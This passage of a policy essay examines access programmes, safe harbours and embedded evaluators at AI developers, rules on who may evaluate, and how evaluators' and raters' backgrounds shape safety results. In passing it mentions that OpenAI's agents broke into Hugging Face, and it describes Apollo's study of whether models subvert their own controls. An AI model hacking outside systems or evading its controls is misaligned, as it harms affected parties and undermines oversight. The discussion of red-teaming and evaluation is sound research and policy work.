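Eligibility rules exclude some people before they apply. A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can't use its programme. OpenAI says it is especially interested in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, but it also requires an affiliation, so a nurse who has noticed a chatbot giving dangerous advice about insulin would first have to find a university or nonprofit. An applicant's topic also affects their chances. A linguist who studies how models treat regional dialects would fit OpenAI's interest in fairness and representation, but might struggle to persuade Anthropic that the work is a high priority for alignment.

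Applicants then have to wait for a decision, which Anthropic makes monthly. Somebody who applies to OpenAI just after the September review waits until December for a decision and then several more weeks for the credits, so the process can take about four months. This delay is harder on a student with a six-month project, who might have to pay for the tests or abandon them, than on a tenured professor, who can do something else in the meantime.

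Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and replies only to the successful ones. This is understandable because the programme is free and individual replies would take a lot of staff time. But an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the proposal was weak, the topic was wrong or a better-known researcher had the same idea. People with a friend at the company can ask, but others may reasonably decide not to try again.

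The awards are small. A thousand dollars may be plenty for a study of short answers to a few hundred questions, but it may not cover tests of agents, which can involve long tasks, several models and many repetitions. The credits also don't pay salaries, so researchers need another source of income.

Applicants who are given access for red teaming can still lose it by doing that work, which consists largely of asking for things that the rules forbid. Anthropic says it will take its usual enforcement action when an account's prompts exceed its thresholds for violations. It offers two alternatives. Researchers who specialise in jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) can apply to a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults. Those who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process for an exemption.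 This second route makes sense as a way of vetting people, because the employee can vouch for them, but it also favours people who already know somebody at Anthropic.

When credits run out or expire, researchers have to apply again. OpenAI does not extend unused credits or transfer them to a new institution, so a doctoral student who takes a job at another university also has to reapply.

Both programmes make the public interface cheaper to use, but neither gives deeper access, and winning credits does not bring a researcher closer to a pre-release model. Anthropic states that it reserves non-public models for a very limited number of testing partnerships, which are separate from its programme.

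### The case for safe harbours

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues complained that such programmes represented too little of the research community, had too little funding and lacked independence from companies' interests. The last two problems can worsen the first. A company with few people to read applications will tend to reply to applicants whose names it recognises, and a company that chooses its own examiners can favour those who share its values, perhaps without intending to. The paper reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances of getting into the company's programmes.

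The evidence for this was thin, since it came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues rather than a count of who applied and who got in. They acknowledged that their sample was skewed because it left out people who had no access or were put off by the legal risk. Those people would probably have had worse experiences, so the skew may well make the problem look smaller than it was. Two years later, Anthropic's exemption for its employees' close collaborators also fits the complaint quite well, although it concerns permission to red-team rather than admission to the programme.

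The paper's larger concern was the treatment of researchers who test without permission. The main companies' terms of service forbade much of the prompting that red teaming requires. The paper reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and described Midjourney, which makes an image generator, as the most prolific. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who was investigating whether its system reproduced copyrighted images. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has banned the researcher's credit card and email address.

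Researchers also feared lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who circumvent technical protections. It is unclear whether either law covers a cleverly worded prompt, and a graduate student can hardly afford a court case to settle the question. Some researchers responded by choosing milder attacks or showing their results only to close contacts. Fear of being sued can therefore affect which dangers people study as well as how many people study them.

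One of the two voluntary commitments Longpre and colleagues proposed is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith under published rules. The tester must report vulnerabilities promptly, keep the details private for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They argued that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. But a company can't waive criminal law, so a tester who made an image generator produce illegal pictures would still need the government to protect them from prosecution.

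A technical safe harbour protects the account. Here the difficulty is that a red-teamer and a criminal may type exactly the same prompt. The paper offered two ways to distinguish them:

- **Review before testing.** The company lets universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers. Each organisation gets its own API keys, decides who can use them and takes responsibility for misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary of this kind for research on Meta's social media data.
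- **Review after a suspension.** Researchers register their plans in advance. If the company suspends an account anyway, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

Handing review to universities would take the choice of evaluators away from people with a commercial interest in the result, but it might not widen the range of evaluators much. The paper warns that a company might pick only a few partners or leave out its critics, and it calls for the approved institutions to include international universities and groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. But its sketch of the appeals process includes a check on whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution, which an artist working alone would fail. The legal safe harbour would serve that artist better because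 it depends on what people do rather than where they work.

OpenAI acted first, in January 2024, after seeing an early draft of the paper. It extended its existing safe harbour for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained somewhat unclear. The current terms of the two access programmes fall well short of the full proposal. OpenAI directs suspended researchers to an appeal through its help centre and mentions no independent reviewer. Anthropic reserves the right to reject applications for any reason, whereas the paper proposed that companies give every applicant an answer and a justification.

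### Evaluators inside the companies

A few organisations have gained far more access than anyone had in 2024, while the programmes for ordinary researchers have changed little. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies should have outside evaluators working inside them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do so.

Anthropic began with Faculty, an Accenture business, and pays for its work. Accenture was already a commercial partner, and the two companies run a joint business group under a deal announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture seems not to meet.

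In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes a system with three tiers. In the lowest tier, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Freedom to publish therefore increases with access, which makes sense if both depend on trust. But it also means that an evaluator Anthropic doesn't yet trust has the least opportunity to find faults and needs Anthropic's permission to publish any it does find.

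OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's agreement is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. METR's team at Anthropic is the same size but works on rather different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
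| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their own controls, and whether anyone could detect it |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, records and checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
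| What the company can ask to remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of material it was and whether removing it was justified | How the removal affects its conclusions |

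Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, but the records didn't show it and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not what. Apollo regards the right to explain these limits as essential to the agreement.

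The other three agreements are narrower still in some respects. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. It will instead examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will look inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

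thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that they break Altman's promise. Employees have access to the company's internal chat and don't leave after six weeks. More importantly, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says that it wrote the protocols with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, and calls this a first phase. A second phase with wider questions would make that description convincing. For now, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the employee-level access that both companies promised.

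Evaluators learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who, according to the company, had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

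The two accounts could both be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules said. But according to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and their colleagues will have noticed. OpenAI's new agreements make it clearer which employees can talk to Apollo by letting OpenAI choose them. According to Infobae, Apollo must also send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI.

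In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Krell pointed out that those examiners come in teams, rotate their staff and have decades of practice. Six researchers who try to read everything an employee could read will spend much of their time keeping up and will have to choose what to ignore. Their backgrounds and interests could easily influence that choice.

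METR, Apollo and Transluce already belonged to the small British and American group that does most outside testing. Embedding has let this group see much more but has so far brought in few outsiders.

### The security case for narrow access

Developers have a serious security reason to limit what evaluators can access. They can't recall stolen weights, and each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or deceive. A model without safeguards could also help an attacker before the evaluator has finished reporting the danger. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", protecting training data and weights, and having assessors show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, but these don't invalidate the security argument.

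Requiring evaluators to pass a security review makes them less representative. Secure offices, vetted staff and experienced lawyers are expensive, and organisations that already have them are likely to be in rich countries and to have worked with AI companies before. A four-person team in Dhaka might fail the review even if it knows far more than they do about how a model could inflame tensions during a local election.

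The forum's principle also lets whoever chooses the question largely determine how much access an evaluator gets. An evaluator needs only a copy of the model and the test to repeat a developer's test, but needs much more to find out whether the developer ran the right test. If the developer chooses a narrow question, narrow access will always be enough to answer it.

Developers can address the security worry by controlling where evaluators work instead of how much they see. METR's researchers use Anthropic-issued laptops, and OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure environment on its premises. The company can then show evaluators a great deal without letting any of it leave the building. This works less well for people who live on another continent and can't get a visa, though a developer could presumably set up secure rooms in more than one city.

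Another answer, proposed in an opinion piece in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, is to withhold instructions for misuse but still publish the evaluator's conclusion. The company could correct errors and flag dangerous details, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public version would also include the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement. The terms reported so far for Anthropic and OpenAI do not go quite this far, since the company itself requests removals.

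For models already on sale, security is a much weaker reason to restrict testing. Criminals will ignore the terms of service, but the terms may lead honest researchers to study something safer. Longpre and colleagues worried that criminals would then know more about a model's weaknesses than the people trying to fix them. Security is a strong reason to restrict access to weights, unguarded models and working methods of attack, but it does not seem to justify ignoring a suspended researcher's appeal or barring an evaluator from reporting that a monitor was switched off.

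### Who the rules allow to evaluate

Developers currently choose most of their own evaluators, but a growing number of standards, laws and proposals limit that choice. These measures deal mainly with evaluators' independence and, less directly, with their competence.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard behind the recommendation of at least 20 days for many evaluations, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency, so it addresses the terms on which evaluators work more than who they are. The one-page White House accord requires less. Its pledge on outside evaluators requires independence in name, but CNBC notes that what access evaluators will have and whom they will report to remain unsettled. A company could satisfy the wording with an evaluator it selects and pays.

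Illinois goes further by requiring audits of the largest developers under its audit law, SB 315, but the developer still commissions the audit. Companies hire financial auditors the same way, which can work if an auditor would lose more by approving bad accounts than by losing a client. AI auditing is too new for anyone to be confident that its auditors face similar incentives.

A more ambitious idea is to have the government decide who qualifies. In June 2025, the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed "independent verification organisations", which a government would license to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. A licence would presumably require technical competence as well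 as independence.

Several legislatures have taken up the proposal. The federal FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, includes licensed verification organisations as a key provision. Fathom helped to draft it, and OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports that provision. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for such organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards licensing.

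With a registry, developers and citizens can see who claims to be an auditor, and the state has somewhere to record complaints. Under a licensing scheme, the state can refuse applicants, which makes the licensing body very powerful. If that body defines competence as experience of testing frontier models, it will admit the organisations that already have access and exclude almost everyone else. It could instead license some evaluators for narrower work, such as testing medical advice in particular languages, where relevant experience is much more widespread.

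Freedman's and the companies' arguments for these measures don't depend on evaluators resembling the public. Two international panels do have rules about their composition. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects. Members need current scientific or technical expertise in AI and must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The Commission must also ensure fair gender and geographical representation.

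The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 calls for expertise and for balance by geography and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The secretary-general recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them, so governments from every region have some say. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

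| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Current scientific or technical expertise in AI | Expertise in AI and related fields |
| Independence | No ties that compromise independence from AI providers | Personal capacity; disclosure of conflicts |
| Makeup | Fair gender and geographical representation | Balance by geography and gender; at most two members per nationality or affiliation |
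| Who selects | European Commission | Secretary-general recommends; General Assembly appoints |

The EU's rule is stricter about links to industry, while the UN's is stricter about nationality. A numerical limit is crude, but it is much easier to enforce than "fair" representation, and it prevents a few countries with large AI industries from filling the panel. Both bodies seek balance among people who are already experts, as Mansbridge recommended, so neither gives up much competence. But either rule would allow a panel of professors who attended the same few universities and share the same politics.

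The two panels also have different powers. The EU's panel can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf. The UN's panel assesses existing research. It has the most exact rule about the makeup of its membership, but its mandate gives it no right to test an unreleased model.

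## How evaluators' backgrounds may affect which harms are tested

Rules that balance a panel by gender and geography make most sense if members' backgrounds affect what the panel does. Critics of AI safety think they do, because the people who work in a field influence which harms seem urgent there, and that influences which tests people build and fund. For example, someone who came to AI safety through essays about losing control of AI might test whether an agent can copy itself to another computer, while someone whose relatives were rejected by a landlord's software might test how a model ranks tenants.

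Evaluators' backgrounds could affect what they worry about, and those worries could affect which tests they build, but either step might not hold. People from different backgrounds might worry about much the same things, or they might have different worries but build whatever tests their funders and customers want. No study appears to have examined both steps together, so the evidence for each has to come from separate sources.

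### Whether background affects what people worry about

The best evidence on this question comes from a survey of AI researchers in general, few of whom are likely to be evaluators. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed about 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked each person what worried them most about AI and sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Based on feminist sociology, they had expected marginalised researchers to have different priorities.

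Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8 per cent against 4). This fits the critics' claim, but more than nine in ten women named something else. If a field went from 80 per cent men to 50 per cent, and its men and women answered as they did in this survey, the share naming bias would rise from about 5 per cent to 6. A small increase can still matter, because one person who raises the subject at a planning meeting may be enough to get a test built. But these figures give no reason to expect that hiring more women would by itself greatly change a field's priorities.

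Beliefs about the technology divided researchers at least as much as gender did. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds can) was inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent compared with 2). This is partly trivial, since people who don't expect very powerful AI have little reason to fear it, but it suggests that a field with a good mix of genders and nationalities could still have a narrow set of worries if people join because they share a forecast about AI.

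O'Donovan and colleagues did not test whether the written answers differed by country or ethnicity, so their findings can't be used to compare the concerns of researchers from different countries or ethnic groups. The survey was in English, and only 17 per cent of respondents worked in low- or middle-income countries, mostly China and India. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

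Only about 3 per cent of all respondents named existential risk, which makes frontier evaluators look unusual even among AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues go a bit too far in seeing this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent, which is what evaluators look for when they test for hacking and weapons skills. Respondents could also name only one worry, and someone can think extinction is unlikely but well worth testing for. The survey took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so researchers might answer differently now.

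When O'Donovan and colleagues offered AI researchers a list of harms from a 2023 survey of the British public, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They agreed on these although 81 per cent of the researchers were men and 71 per cent had PhDs. The groups disagreed far more about whether AI is worth its risks, with 28 per cent of the public thinking the risks outweighed the benefits, against 9 per cent of researchers. The comparison is loose, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public survey covered only Britain. But if evaluators resemble other AI researchers, their backgrounds may matter less when they list the risks than when they judge how much risk is acceptable.

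### The harms in developers' safety frameworks

Which harms are tested in frontier models depends largely on developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangers a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, argues that these frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that the evaluations then influence which research gets funded and published. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but they are plausible.

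The frameworks mostly cover the same risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination. If a model gave Black users systematically worse advice about housing or jobs, most of these frameworks would not require the company to add safeguards.

Silva identifies two exceptions, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The chipmaker Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. The Canadian developer Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Companies can therefore include discrimination in their frameworks, and the others have chosen not to.

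Companies can test for bias without mentioning it in a framework. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) scored the detail of developers' published reports from 0 to 3. On bias, Google averaged 2.0, Cohere 1.8, OpenAI 1.5, Anthropic 1.2 and Nvidia 0, though Nvidia had only two models in the data and they may be older than its framework. A framework is therefore a poor guide to which tests a company publishes, but a better guide to which results it has promised to act on and, probably, to which outsiders it invites in. For example, none of OpenAI's four embedded projects is about discrimination.

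### What safety researchers publish

Silva's main evidence is a count of research papers, based on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then checked the likely safety and ethics papers more closely and dropped those that dealt with the subject only in passing, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded the papers' methods, the harms they mentioned and how they addressed race.

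| | Safety | Ethics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers, overtaking ethics papers in 2025. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

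Silva interprets these results through the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were the whole of humanity. On this view, AI safety researchers call a harm a catastrophe if it would affect him and bias if it falls on other people. Silva derives three expectations from Wynter's work, and all three held. The study specifies which results would have contradicted them, such as research on race growing alongside safety research at the mainstream conferences.

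However, the figures depend heavily on definitions. Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems that addresses misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe, and puts most research on making ordinary models robust in the reliability category. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, and only 27 per cent of the papers they classed as safety fell into Silva's safety category. Robustness was already widely studied in 2020, so the broader definition would probably show a field that started larger and grew more slowly.

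The gap between 11 and 78 per cent also partly reflects how the study classified and counted papers. It defines ethics papers by harm to people and groups, so a high figure for them was guaranteed. For safety papers, a mention of catastrophic risk alone does not count, so an abstract about preventing a model from helping to start a pandemic could be recorded as mentioning no harm to people. The 11 per cent figure shows that safety researchers rarely mention in an abstract whom AI hurts in ordinary use, but it can't show that they are indifferent to human suffering.

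Subject matter explains some of this. More than a third of the safety papers are about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and only 2 per cent of those mention harm to people. The share is 22 per cent for papers on red teaming and 46 per cent for papers on auditing and third-party evaluation, though there were only 13 papers in that last group.

The finding on race has a similar problem, which Silva acknowledges. Papers on social bias in language models were to be classified as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, so the finding that safety papers ignore race is partly a result of the classification rule. The study therefore also examines all 254 papers that deal substantially with race, whatever their category. Only three of them described the racial harm in the language of safety, and 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences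 that published 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

The study's strongest evidence includes papers that found that toxicity filters and alignment training work badly for speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety measures, but a safety researcher who searches for the field's usual terms might never come across them.

The labels seem reliable enough for differences this large. A second language model from a different family gave the same label 85 per cent of the time on whether an abstract mentioned social harm. One author checked the abstracts where the two models' labels differed, but nobody checked those where they matched, so errors shared by both models could have been missed.

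A bigger limitation is that Silva classified papers but recorded nothing about the people who wrote them. The study gives a good picture of what the field publishes at conferences, but it can't show that the field's makeup is the reason. It also leaves out preprints, journals and industry reports, where organisations like METR and the AI Security Institute publish much of their work. This omission probably helps explain why only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, a number Silva finds surprisingly low for a field preoccupied with catastrophe.

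### What developers and outsiders report testing

Reuel and colleagues examined evaluations in 186 reports that developers released with their models and in 248 later sources, mostly third-party studies and leaderboards. They scored each on seven social topics, from 0 for nothing reported to 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

These averages aren't quite comparable. A developer that reported nothing on a topic scored 0, whereas third-party studies seem to have counted only for the topics they covered. Developers left about two-thirds of the entries in their release reports blank, and these zeros largely explain their low average. Counting only the entries they filled in would raise it to about 1.8, by a rough calculation from the paper's appendices. Third parties still gave more detail, but the gap is about half as wide. The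 scores also measure how fully people described their tests, not how good the tests were.

The topics differ a lot. In the table below, a third-party result means one model's result in one source.

| Topic | Developer release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
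| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

The bottom row may partly reflect that evaluators have never labelled data for a living, but outsiders also can't easily report on labellers' pay and conditions unless the developer discloses them. A former content moderator would be more likely than most evaluators to ask about these, but would still need the company's records to get an answer.

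Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people who build or evaluate models suggest that incentives strongly affect which harms are tested. One interviewee, at a for-profit company, said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations are often run only if they help the product or regulation requires them. Others said that companies attend to toxic content because it could damage their reputation. Toxic content is also easier to define than bias.

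Changes in reporting over time also suggest that companies' incentives explain their choices better than their staff's backgrounds do. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Although a company's staff can change in two years, commercial and political incentives can change much faster. The ten interviews are a small sample, and seven of the interviewees were in the United States, but they are still the most direct evidence about why companies leave tests out.

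Third parties most often tested American models, followed by Chinese ones, which Reuel and colleagues attribute mainly to those models' popularity. The study's regional figures, including those in the appendices, are based on where a model's developer is located, not where its evaluators are, so a Nigerian researcher's test of ChatGPT is included in the American total. Evaluators from poorer countries may well be scarce, but the study doesn't show this.

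Reuel and colleagues also excluded reports by METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute because they covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. The third parties in their study are therefore mostly not the evaluators who get early access to frontier models. Many outsiders test for social harms, but they generally do so after the model is released.

### Whether fields simply divide the labour

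Defenders of the frontier evaluators can reply that catastrophes threaten everyone, so an evaluator who helps to prevent one serves people of every race and country without resembling them. They can also argue that it is reasonable for these evaluators to specialize while other researchers study bias. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, made a stronger version of the argument in a 2023 interview that Silva quotes. He said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

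Ethics papers outnumber safety papers by nearly two to one over the six years in Silva's data, and their annual number almost quadrupled. This gives the cardiologist argument some support and is some evidence against what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that worry about speculative catastrophes takes talent, money and attention from people whom AI already harms. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ethics papers became a slightly smaller share of papers at mainstream conferences and the counts don't include grants.

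Safety and ethics specialists also need to talk to one another, and it is unclear how much they do. Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote papers with whom across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. But they also classed 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as "mixed". A few keywords are enough for an author to be classed this way, and it is hard to see how so many mixed authors fit with the 83 per cent. There is probably a real separation, but these figures don't show how deep it is. They also don't show that the two groups have different backgrounds, since scientists in any field mostly write papers with people who study the same thing.

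Tegmark's version doesn't show that every spare hour should go into preventing extinction, even though extinction would make everything else irrelevant. Whether it should depends on how much the extra hour reduces the risk and what else it could achieve. Many of the disasters that evaluators test for also fall far short of extinction. An engineered disease or an attack on a power grid would probably do the most harm in places with few hospitals or unreliable electricity. Everybody has an interest in preventing such disasters, but people may reasonably disagree about which to guard against first.

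Some problems also involve both fields. Safeguards can fail in languages with little training data, as Longpre and colleagues noted, so someone who wants help with a weapon can try asking in one of those languages. Evaluators who speak only English may not think to test this. This is a reason to want varied evaluators even if one cares only about preventing catastrophe.

The more serious problem with appealing to a division of labour is that the two groups of specialists have very different amounts of power. Some evaluators of catastrophic risk get access to models before release, and their results can oblige a company to add safeguards. Evaluators of bias mostly publish after release and have to hope that embarrassment or regulation will make companies respond. The higher stakes of catastrophic risk may justify this difference, but that is a claim about whose worries deserve priority, which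 the appeal to a division of labour was supposed to avoid.

There is also a practical defence, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Ethics researchers often ask for things like justice or inclusion, which engineers can't readily turn into model changes. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said there are "no evals" for bias. This difficulty may explain some of the gaps, but it can be overcome, since third parties have published 465 results on bias.

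### Separating makeup from money and subject matter

The evidence that incentives affect which harms are tested is more direct than the evidence that evaluators' backgrounds do. People inside companies describe dropping tests for commercial and political reasons. The clearest figure on background is a gap of four percentage points between men and women, most of whom have probably never evaluated a frontier model.

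Even a strong correlation between background and research topic would be hard to interpret, because people choose their fields. Suppose women who care about discrimination tend to go into AI ethics, where there are jobs and grants for studying it. AI ethics would then have more women and more work on discrimination, but hiring more women at METR might change little about which harms it tests, since its applicants would already like its mission.

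Researchers could make some progress with Silva's data by asking the people who wrote the papers about their backgrounds and funding, then comparing those who work on the same subject and have the same funder. If women studying red teaming on a given grant programme tested for bias twice as often as men studying it on the same programme, neither the funding nor the subject could easily explain the difference. But the comparison would leave out people who wanted to enter the field and couldn't.

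A better test would be an experiment in which a developer or government gave several teams the same unreleased model, budget and deadline. The teams would have similar expertise but different backgrounds, and each would propose tests independently. Judges who didn't know who wrote each proposal could then count the distinct harms and rate their seriousness. The organisers could also give half the teams an open brief and tell the other half to look for catastrophic risks. If the brief affected the proposals much more than the teams' backgrounds did, the choice of who writes the brief would matter more than the choice of evaluators.

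Researchers could also check whether evaluators with much the same staff start running different tests when a large donor adds or drops a topic. They could compare this with an evaluator whose staff changes while its donors and mission stay the same. METR's rapid growth might provide such a case, if METR published what new staff wanted to test when they arrived and what it then let them do.

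## How the mix of raters and testers changes a safety result

There is little direct evidence on whether evaluators' backgrounds change which tests they build. Researchers have studied much more closely how people judge whether a model's answers are harmful, which is a later step in many evaluations. Several studies have shown the same answers to people of different backgrounds and compared their judgements.

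### From ratings to a score

To measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, an evaluator first recruits raters, either by taking whoever is available online or by filling quotas for age, gender or ethnicity. The evaluator then writes instructions about what counts as harmful, collects the raters' labels and combines them into one label per answer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most such tasks use only three to five raters per item. If a group makes up a fifth of the pool and each answer goes to five raters chosen at random, about a third of the answers will have no rater from that group.

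Some of each rater's answers are combined before the raters' votes are counted. Aroyo and colleagues asked each rater 16 questions about a chatbot's reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers counted that as a vote that the reply was unsafe. The vote had the same weight whether the rater thought the reply promoted a brand or could get somebody killed.

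Suppose ten raters judge one answer, eight from group A and two from group B. Two raters from group A and both raters from group B call it unsafe. The evaluator labels an answer unsafe if its score is above 0.5.

| How the evaluator combines the ratings | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 4 of 10 = 0.4 | Safe |
| Both groups weighted equally | 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 | Unsafe |
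| Only group B counts, because the answer is about group B | 1 | Unsafe |

The ratings are the same in every row. If *w* is group B's share of the total weight, the score is 0.25 + 0.75*w*, which exceeds 0.5 when *w* is more than a third. A majority vote here gives B a weight of 0.2 simply because two of the ten recruits came from B, though it can seem neutral because nobody has to write down any weights. The choice of weights determines whom the score represents. Weighting by each group's share of the population would make it represent the public, equal weights treat the groups as equals whatever their size, and counting only B gives the decision to the people the answer is about.

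Equal weighting makes the score less precise when one group is small. Each rater from B now counts four times as much as each rater from A, so if one of the two raters from B had said "safe", the score would have dropped to 0.375 and the label would have changed. The evaluator can't tell whether people in B generally find the answer harmful or whether these two raters happened to be strict. By a standard formula, ten ratings weighted like this are about as precise as six unweighted ones. Recruiting more people from B at the start would be better.

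The result also depends on the cut-off. An evaluator who flagged any answer that at least 30 per cent of raters objected to would call this one unsafe under all three methods.

### How much groups differ

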